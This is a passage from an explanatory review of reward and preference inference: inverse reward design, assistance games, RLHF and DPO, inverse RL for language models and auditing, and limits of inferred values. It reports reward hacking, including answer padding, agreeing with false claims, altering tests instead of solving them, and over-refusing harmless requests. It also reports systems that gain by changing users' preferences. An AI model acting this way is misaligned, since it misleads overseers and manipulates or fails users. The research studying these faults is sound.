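### Written rewards and untouched vases

A reward function that someone writes by hand can also be treated as evidence of what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. Alice never thinks about lava, so the reward function gives it an arbitrary score, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into the lava.

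Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well where they expect the robot to operate:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × the true reward that a robot following the written one would earn in the training environment).

The training environment contains no lava, so scores of −10, 0 and +10 for lava would all have produced the same behaviour there. The robot can't learn lava's score from what Alice wrote, so it should remain uncertain about it. This uncertainty makes no difference if the robot maximises expected reward, because the average of the three scores is still 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample possible reward functions and plan for the worst one at each step.

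In simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot avoided the lava far more reliably than one that followed the written reward literally. When two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, it headed for a target that both detected. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still avoided lava when the written reward used those measurements directly, but it did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. In that case, the robot had to find a reward function of the raw measurements that matched behaviour based on the labels, and also work out how uncertain to be about that function.

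The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having it ask the designer in such cases. Their experiments did not include real designers, who may make more systematic mistakes than the formula assumes. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers who write a separate reward function for each environment, and combines these functions as evidence about one true reward.

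Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, infer people's preferences from how they have left their surroundings. Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest route. As Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* explains, if Alice didn't care about the vase, it would probably have been broken already. Suppose she would knock it over on half her trips across the room if she didn't care about it, and never if she did. After five trips, an intact vase is 32 times as likely if she cares about it as if she doesn't. A worn carpet would suggest that Alice doesn't mind walking on it.

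In general, the robot adds up every past that could have led to the present state:

P(state now | θ) = Σ P(past | θ), over all pasts that end in that state.

The algorithm uses maximum causal entropy to assign a probability to each possible past. It then looks for the θ that makes the present state most probable, and adds the resulting reward function to the one Alice specified.

In a simulated room, a robot using the new method reached the door without breaking the vase. When the researchers added a moving toy train, a robot following a simpler rule, which penalised every change to the room, immediately broke the train to stop it moving. With the new method, the robot learned that the train's position didn't matter but that breaking it did. It also learned to pick apples after seeing two in a basket, and to replace the train's battery after seeing that one of two spares had gone.

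The method failed to protect a vase that was nowhere near Alice's usual route, because she would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it. Shah and colleagues also give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did nothing to put there. Their algorithm requires the transition probabilities, the relevant features and a rough estimate of how long Alice has been acting. It also isn't clear that a robot should start picking apples when Alice has asked for something else.

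### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with about 20 possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose a point for each mistake.

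PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly at this. An assistant that doesn't yet know the plan usually places blocks wrongly, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. Even with extra help in training, its assistant built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess:

1. **Predict.** A neural network takes in everything both players have done so far. It estimates which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next.
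2. **Search.** The assistant simulates many possible continuations using these predictions, in the same way that the program AlphaZero searches through chess moves, and picks a promising action.
3. **Learn.** After each batch of games, training adjusts the network towards the actual plans, the person's actual moves and the choices that the search recommended.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with two assistants modelled on common ways of training AI systems. One predicted what the person would do next and did it, like software that completes a programmer's code. The other had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The first two columns of figures come from tests with a simulated builder, and the ratings come from 16 people.

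| Assistant | Builder's actions per house | Share of house built by assistant | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitates a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Each participant built one house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in random order: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the other blocks like those.

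This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal while helping with it. But the goal was a complete blueprint that the researchers had put on the participant's screen. It never changed, and every block counted equally. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to goals that people describe in words and revise as they go.

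An assistant that can talk also has to decide when to ask a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected reward of asking with that of acting at once. Suppose the right action earns a reward of 10, a wrong one earns nothing, the assistant is 70% sure which is right, and asking the person a question reduces the reward by 1. If a mistake can't be corrected, the expected reward is 7 for acting and 10 − 1 = 9 for asking, so the assistant should ask. If the person can correct a mistake afterwards, and doing so also reduces the reward by 1, the expected reward for acting rises to 7 + 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 9.7, so the assistant should act at once.

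On a benchmark of household tasks, one method satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. The users were language models, which may answer more patiently and consistently than people.

### Expecting a teacher who isn't teaching

A robot that expects people to teach infers more from what they do, which can lead it to false conclusions. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone cross a park to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who knows this but isn't teaching takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When the person takes the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes no teaching, lowers the probability that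 grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A pragmatic robot, which assumes teaching, lowers it to zero. If the person wasn't teaching, the pragmatic robot may therefore be certain that grass is forbidden when it is allowed. A literal robot that watches a teacher is only less sure than it could be.

Milli and Dragan proved that, for average payoffs, the comparison comes out the same way in every game with a shared reward:

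- A teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a non-teacher does, because teaching here means improving on ordinary behaviour for a robot of that kind.
- A non-teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot's strategy is the best response to a non-teacher.

So mistaking a teacher for a non-teacher is never worse than the reverse mistake. They then tested this on paths that 60 people drew through grids of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or deducted points. Some participants earned points only for their own path. Others knew that a learner would study their path, and also earned the learner's points. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with the people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with those who were.

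The pragmatic robot did slightly worse even with the teachers, where it should have had an advantage, though the difference wasn't significant. One reason is that the standard model of teaching described only 70% of the teachers better than the model of ordinary behaviour did. In simulations, this mismatch cut the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90%, which would still have left it ahead, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers' paths much better didn't improve its guesses about the tiles.

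Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one each. The tall shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The low shape needs the next block at the side. The robot starts out 80% sure that the person wants the tall shape, but the person wants the low one and puts a block at the side. The literal robot assumes that the person is not trying to teach it. On that assumption, someone who wanted the tall shape would put the block there half the time, so the robot's probability for the low shape rises only from 20% to 33%. It then completes the tall shape. It would also have done so if the person had put the block on top, so the person has no way to get the low shape.

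A pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean the low shape, because it reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have made it obvious by putting the block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning is enough to reach the best joint strategy in games where each goal can have its own distinguishing action.

Their example also illustrates Milli and Dragan's ranking. If people want the tall shape 80% of the time, the share who get what they want is as follows.

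| | Person who teaches | Person who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

On these numbers, the pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of people teach. But the literal robot fails everyone who wants the low shape, however hard they try, while people the pragmatic robot misunderstands can learn to put the block on top next time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider being able to steer the robot in this way more important than the accuracy of its model of the person. Milli and Dragan's participants drew their paths without seeing what the robot had concluded, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people would adapt.

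*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who adapt to each other over repeated games. It gives each of them an efficient learning rule. Under these rules, the person rarely changes strategy and the assistant keeps up with the changes. The guarantee applies when the person follows their rule.

Another option is to learn from data how people behave around an assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building 18 houses, nine alone and nine with a human helper. They trained AssistanceZero with eight different models of the builder and tested each resulting assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with near-optimal builder models did worst. Those models finished almost the whole house in five minutes, while real people completed 42% of it. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of the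 recorded players with some planning. Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these assistants for the trial with 16 people, so its success didn't depend on the participants following a theory of teaching.

The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) writes only text that a language model can predict with high confidence, and returns control to the programmer where the next step becomes uncertain. It does this without inferring the programmer's goal. The programmer does less routine typing, but still has to make every decision that the assistant could not predict without knowing that goal.

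## How are these ideas used with language models?

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer from a language model, but people can often tell which of two answers is better, even if they couldn't have written either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers a reward function from these comparisons, then trains the model to score well on it.

### Reward models from comparisons

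A person reads a prompt x and two answers, A and B, and picks one. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))).

This is softmax choice with two options, one of the cases that reward-rational choice covers. If A scores 1 point more than B, the person has a 73% chance of picking A. If A scores 3 points more, the chance is 95%. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs the score r. Training adjusts the network to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, and it can then score answers that nobody has compared.

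In the next stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − τ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π₀).

Here y is an answer, π₀ is the language model before this stage, and τ sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. The penalty helps because the reward model is less reliable for answers unlike the ones that people compared.

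Like IRL, RLHF infers a reward function from people's choices by assuming a behavioural model. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes the main difference as the type of evidence, since IRL uses demonstrations and RLHF uses preferences. In RLHF, the person judges behaviour instead of producing it. RLHF also usually treats a whole answer as a single action, so the observer doesn't need transition probabilities or a model of how the person plans. The choices still determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, which is harmless as long as the language model only has to choose among answers to the same prompt.

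Misspecification is a more serious problem. If people pick long answers because they look thorough, the reward model will learn to reward length, and the language model can then raise its score by padding. This is reward hacking, getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also mentions models that agree with users' false statements, or that alter a test instead of solving the problem.

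The method was first developed for video games and simulated robotics. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour in these settings, and trained the agent on a reward function fitted to their choices. OpenAI researchers applied the method to summarising text in 2020 and to following users' instructions in 2022. The 2022 work produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes later systems in which an AI model makes the comparisons instead of a person. For mathematics and programming, developers can often reward correct answers directly, because a program can check them. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) calls this the standard way to train models to reason, and RLHF a popular approach where no such check exists.

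### Reading the reward from the policy

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It uses the fact that the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + τ log Z(x).

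Z(x) can't be calculated in practice because it is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO can therefore adjust the language model directly until the preferences it implies match the recorded ones.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the original model gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. After training, it gives A 40% of the time and B 60%. With τ = 1, and leaving out the shared constant, A's implied reward is log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 and B's is log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29. The difference of 0.98 implies that people prefer A about 73% of the time. A has the higher reward even though the trained model still gives B more often, because the reward depends on how training changed each answer's probability rather than on the probability itself.

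This reward is like the trivial reward log π(a | s), except that it is measured relative to the original model. It too exists no matter how badly the training went.

### Learning a reward from written answers

Developers also train language models on answers written by experts. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the expert's answer, given the tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning, so an early mistake can lead the model into text unlike anything in its training data.

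Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested IRL as an alternative. In their MDP, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. They rewrote IQ-Learn so that it minimises the average over the expert's tokens of

−log π(a | s) + λ × (log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′))².

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The expression in brackets is the reward that the policy implies for the token, and it has the same form as the general formula for rewards that fit causal-entropy behaviour. The second term therefore discourages large implied rewards, and setting λ to zero leaves ordinary fine-tuning.

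In experiments with T5 and PaLM2 models, IRL gave small gains in quality and larger gains in variety on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. For the largest T5 model, with about 3 billion parameters, each IRL training update took 31% longer than an ordinary fine-tuning update. GAIL was harder to use, because it worked on T5 only after ordinary fine-tuning and was very difficult to stabilise on PaLM2.

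Wulfmeier and colleagues had no true reward function to compare with, so they checked whether answers with higher implied rewards also did better on standard measures of quality. The rank correlation was up to 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. The figure for mathematics may be low because the mark depends only on the final number, while the reward covers every token. For ordinary fine-tuning, all the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that ordinary fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IQ-Learn without discounting and so implicitly learns a reward for each token. Wulfmeier and colleagues' results suggest that such a reward may be only weakly related to quality unless training goes beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

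Two later methods learn the reward by training a policy against a critic, as GAIL does. In Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, one language model plays both roles. As the policy, it reasons and writes an answer. It then acts as the critic, comparing this answer with the expert's and either guessing which is the expert's or declaring a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic guesses wrong, and a smaller one for a tie. Because the critic sees both answers, it still has something to compare when the policy is nearly as good as the expert.

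Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the reward to eight features that a person can inspect. These are an answer's length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, PARED, uses these features to train a simple classifier to distinguish expert answers from the model's own, and rewards the model for answers that look like the expert's. The table compares both methods with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers. The first three rows are from Cai and colleagues, and the rest are from Wiliński and colleagues, whose results leave out ties.

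| Task, model and measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Learned reward only | Fine-tuning, then learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct | 40.7% | 54.4% | – |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B, correct | 42.3% | 57.5% | – |
| Poems, Qwen2.5 7B, wins against the expert's poem | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |
| Chat with adults and children, Qwen2.5 3B, 4,000 expert answers, wins against the original model | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
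| The same with 500 expert answers | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| The same with 4,000 expert answers and Gemma 3 4B | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B, wins against the original model | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

The mathematics results are the strongest evidence, because a program checked the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning slightly lowered the 7B model's score from 44.2%. RARO raised it considerably, but not as high as training with a checker did (66.2%). After training, the critic also raised a 1.5B model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6% by picking the best of 16 attempts in a knockout tournament.

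The chat results are less certain. AI models wrote the expert answers, and another AI model judged the results. On Gemma, training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings after fine-tuning won 75.9% of comparisons and PARED won 61.8%, but PARED was the better method on Qwen.

PARED's features also let Wiliński and colleagues see a reward hack develop. The expert answers averaged 532 tokens, and the first classifier learned to associate length with expertise. When they kept this classifier fixed, the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, the classifier rated an expert answer above one of the model's in only about 8% of pairs, but the model won just 58.1% of comparisons with the original model. Retraining the classifier on the model's latest answers kept them near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate in the table. A reward function fitted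 to one set of answers therefore became unreliable once training had changed the model's answers.

### Inferring what a trained model was rewarded for

Other researchers apply IRL to language models themselves, treating a model's answers as demonstrations and looking for the reward that would explain them. This could help audit a model whose developers haven't disclosed how they trained it, or don't know what it learned.

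In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, so they knew the true reward function. They then looked for a reward function that scored the trained model's harmless text above the original model's toxic text by a margin. The recovered functions correctly classified 84% and 89% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic.

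They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the chance of a toxic continuation was 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after the original training and 12.4% before it. For the larger model, the figures were 22.3%, 22.2% and 23.7%. The larger model's match means little, because the original training had hardly changed its behaviour.

Many reward functions fitted about equally well. Among eight good ones for the smaller model, some gave large penalties for toxic text and others gave large rewards for harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, since a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But it is a weakness for an audit, because the choice would reflect the developer's preferences rather than what the model learned. The researchers had also already sorted the examples by toxicity, so the method did not have to identify toxicity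 as the relevant feature.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead. They assume that a trained model "prefers" its own answer to the original model's, and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to each pair. The reward is a weighted sum of features taken from inside the language model. For toxicity, the recovered reward picked the right answer in 75% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. For helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both.

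The data arrived in five rounds. When Bou and colleagues trained a new 1-billion-parameter model on the average reward function after the first round, it avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". The reward functions from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true one and produced fluent answers. Accuracy on pairs would not have predicted this difference. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 76% after a single round of inference and 75% after five, although the distribution was far narrower after five. The uncertainty estimates were also useful because they rose when the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords, which hardly affected an ordinary toxicity classifier.

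Beigi and colleagues tested reward recovery with Llama-2-7B and five known reward models. They trained a neural network to identify the one answer in a set of five that came from the trained model, with the other four coming from the model before training. The optimal score for an answer is log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt, where π and π₀ are the probabilities of the answer under the trained and untrained models. DPO uses the same quantity, but here it is learned by a separate network that researchers can examine. The recovered reward agreed with the true one on 84–88% of pairs. New models trained on the recovered reward won 46–49% of comparisons with the original trained models, where 50% would mean no difference.

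They then split the recovered reward into simpler features and looked for those that were unusually active in known examples of reward hacking. In a model that refused too many requests, these features included stock refusals and safety phrases. Penalising them cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. But the search needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so it can't find kinds of hacking nobody has noticed. The recovered reward also reflects only what training changed, so flattery would not stand out if the original model already flattered users and training didn't change that.

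### Inferring preferences from ordinary computer use

In several systems from 2026, a language model describes a person in sentences, instead of reward weights, based on records of their computer use. *PersonalAlign* (2026) includes a prompt for listing a user's preferences among apps, each with a level of confidence, or "None" when the evidence is weak. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) infers beliefs, traits and intentions from web browsing. It assumes that users act rationally given what they saw on the screen, but habits violate this assumption.

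Zhao, Yang and colleagues (*Behavior Latticing*, 2026) inferred users' motives from screenshots and asked the users whether the inferences were right. Their system takes screenshots for at least four days. A language model turns them into factual observations, groups the observations that might share a motive, and proposes an explanation for each group. It then repeats the process on the explanations from different days. For example, one participant habitually checked Instagram likes, programming rankings and other people's salaries. The model linked these habits and concluded that this person judged themselves by external measures.

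Nine participants gave 174 ratings of statements about themselves, on a scale from −3 to 3. Half the statements came from this system and half from an earlier one that mostly reports what a user does.

| Average rating | Inferred motives | Earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| "This statement about me is accurate" | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| Reveals something important about who I am | 1.17 | −0.37 |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. In a second study, 12 other people rated actions that an AI assistant proposed to take for them. Actions based on the inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing the person's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

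These ratings show that users largely accepted the inferences, but that is weaker evidence than an independent check would provide. People often agree with general statements about their character that would fit almost anyone. Each participant rated only statements drawn from their own records, so the study can't show how many statements drawn from a stranger's records they would also have accepted as true of themselves.

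The participants did reject some inferences. One said that several statements were true of her only during spring break, when the system collected its data. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes treating browsing and chat logs as evidence of intentions that change, and judging an assistant partly by later outcomes. For another participant, the system inferred that cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but did not consider this a problem, and more data might not have helped the system recognize that.

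## Can an inferred reward function stand for a person's values?

The man who enjoyed cooking with friends could tell the researchers that they had misread him. Researchers who fit a reward function only to behaviour never get that correction, so it matters which fact about a person the function represents.

Suppose Dan spends Friday evening scrolling through his phone out of habit, though he would rather watch a film. On reflection, he thinks he should spend his evenings practising the piano. He had also promised to look after his sister's children that night, but put her off with an excuse. What Dan does, what he wants, what he approves of on reflection and what he is obliged to do are all different.

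An observer who assumes softmax choice and sees many such Fridays will give scrolling the highest reward, which describes what Dan tends to choose. An observer who also models habit correctly might recover his wish to watch a film. The piano and the promise affect the reward function only through the evenings when Dan acts on them, and even then the observer may misread them. If Dan babysits one night, for example, he may seem to enjoy children's company. *Data for IRL*, a blog post about what it would take to learn human values this way, notes that social norms often override people's own values, and that an observer who doesn't know the norm can't tell the two apart. A reward function also scores each state separately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a function therefore can't easily express the wish to keep a promise unless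 the state records that someone made one.

### The hopeful case

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes that a machine's only objective be to satisfy human preferences, that it start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour be its ultimate source of information about them. People may not be able to put their values into words, so he wants machines that respond to those values whatever they turn out to be.

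In a set of slides, Russell adds that there is a vast amount of evidence about human behaviour and people's attitudes towards it. The observer of Dan had no evidence of his attitudes. If Dan complains the next morning that he wasted the evening, this is evidence of what he approves of, and an apology to his sister is evidence of what he owed her. A machine that is uncertain about his values also has a reason to ask him or let him overrule it, as in assistance games. But this uncertainty is useful only if the machine can eventually infer the right answer from the evidence.

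### Unlimited data on behaviour

Paul Christiano doubts that an inferred reward function can stand for a person's values. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how they would answer every possible question about their choices. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers even this version wide open.

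Accurate prediction, the usual standard for a good model, no longer helps. A machine that predicts Dan perfectly can imitate him perfectly, including his scrolling. To do better for Dan than he does for himself, the machine must identify which of his choices are mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem rules out finding them by looking for the simplest explanation. There is also no obvious principle to appeal to. Christiano thinks that asking what the human brain is optimising would most likely lead to something like reproductive success, which nobody wants the machine to pursue.

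Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest constraining the mistakes with resource rationality, the idea that people's errors come from making sensible use of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. On this view, what Dan does when he is tired is weaker evidence of his values than a decision he makes after a weekend's thought. The theory also makes it implausible that Dan is trying to choose the worst option, since this would take as much effort as choosing the best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the theory may therefore avoid the problem in the theorem.

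This is a better starting point than simplicity, but it is still a normative assumption about which choices to trust. Months of thought can lead some people to choose a career they hate.

A reader of Christiano's post proposed that when a preference is unclear, the machine should protect the person's ability to decide, even if this satisfies fewer preferences. For Dan, that might mean only a reminder about his sister at six o'clock.

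### Helping with a task and running a city

Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. It can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think reward functions suit only some tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost.

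Suppose a shopping assistant infers that Dan will pay 50 cents extra for fresh bread, when he would pay only 30. At worst, it will buy him the wrong loaf. But if a far more capable system used the same reward function to reorganise the city's food supply, it would not account for bakers' jobs or lorries at night. The function omits these because they never varied when Dan chose between loaves.

One response is to learn a separate reward function for each context and switch between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may be adequate for systems with limited scope, but warn that a machine might then have an incentive to manipulate which context it is in. They also point out that the reward models used to train language models usually measure how well an answer meets some criterion, such as following instructions, rather than what is good for the user overall. Collecting more of these models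 therefore wouldn't give a general assistant that overall judgement.

### Preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to making preferences the goal, even if a machine could infer them perfectly. A preference ranks options without including the reasons for the ranking. If Dan would rather spend his evenings on the piano than on films, he may want to master something difficult, or he may want to play at his sister's wedding. Pottery would be a good substitute only in the first case.

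They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which the person evaluates the options by each of several values, weighs these evaluations against each other, and then acts. The second stage can fail. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider them equally good. A reward function can't represent that, because it gives each option a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the person keeps going back and forth, a softmax model will give the options equal value and predict that adding a modest pay rise to one would usually decide the choice, but a person who can't compare freedom with security might keep wavering.

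Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a machine instead with standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant would help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which country is better, put their values ahead of passing requests, and refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this when they ask people to rate answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, although developers describe the result as alignment with human preferences.

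This proposal gives inferred preferences a smaller role but doesn't remove them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant still has to find out what each user wants. It also has to interpret its standards, and a standard like "respect Dan's values" again raises the question of whether the film or the piano expresses those values.

### Preferences that change

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes it as a widely recognised problem that methods for training language models treat preferences as uniform and static. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined what goes wrong when they aren't. They extended the MDP with a "cognitive state", θ, which covers the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change θ. A path's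 total reward is then

Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

but someone has to decide which θ should judge each step.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but once he has seen them he becomes a believer and rates them at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and converting Bob is the best policy. Recommender systems that learn from clicks have a similar objective. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each.

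| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | It pays to convert him |
| Bob's at the end | It pays to convert him even if there is only one step |
| Bob's at the start | If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
| The judgement he would have reached without the system | The system can't help him to develop further, and may still influence him badly |
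| Bob's at each moment, if his views develop as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Bob's at each moment, with the system looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| That of one "correct" version of Bob | Someone has to choose the correct version |
| Every version of Bob must find the result at least as good as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

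The mathematics can't determine which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, few people would object to a teacher who persisted with a child who hated music lessons at first and later loved them.

An observer using IRL risks fitting a reward function to choices that a machine has already shaped, as when Google Maps learned from drivers who were following its directions. If the data come from Bob after his conversion, the reward function will accurately reflect his taste for conspiracy theories.

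A partial remedy is to aim for what people would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this can deal with changes in preferences that come from learning or reflection. But it doesn't determine which preferences to aim for when someone takes up a new way of life or adapts their wishes to an oppressive situation, since neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed.

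Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends whose wishes change, without any theory of which wishes count, and machines might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises. That is plausible for an assistant that people judge by how it treats its users over the years, but much less so for one rewarded in training for each good rating, because it can succeed by changing the user.

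### Inferring values from other values

People also care about many things that they never get a chance to show. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never had to act on this preference, yet anyone can guess it, even about a stranger. The proposal is that people value most things for their expected effects on a smaller number of more basic things, so an observer can infer some values from others. The value of an outcome o is

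V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

Here r(o) is what o is worth in itself. Impact(o, x) is how much the person expects o to change the value they get from another outcome x by making x more or less likely.

The paper's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and the injection −2, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6, so being vaccinated is worth 6 − 2 = 4. An observer who knows this can predict choices Miriam has never faced. A painless nasal spray that cut the risk to 5% would be worth 5, so she would prefer the spray. If she found out she was immune, the injection would be worth −2, and she would refuse it. An ordinary reward function that gave 4 points for being vaccinated would not provide a value for the spray, and it would still predict that she gets the injection if she knows she is immune.

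Another patient might rate flu at only −20 but believe that the vaccine cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. The impact is again 6, so both this patient and Miriam get vaccinated. Once they learn the true figures, the vaccine is still worth 4 to Miriam, but 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 to the other patient. The observer could have predicted this difference only by knowing what each of them believed.

False beliefs raise a further problem, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open. Suppose a smoker rates the pleasure of smoking at 5 and a serious illness at −100, and believes that smoking adds one percentage point to the risk of illness. The formula then gives smoking a value of 4. If smoking really adds 20 points, the value is −15. Both calculations are correct, but the formula doesn't determine which value a machine should act on.

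The approach works best for things people want as a means to something else. But Dan may think he should keep his promise even if breaking it would do no harm. The formula can include this value in r(o), but the observer then has to learn it directly.

### Rules that people won't break

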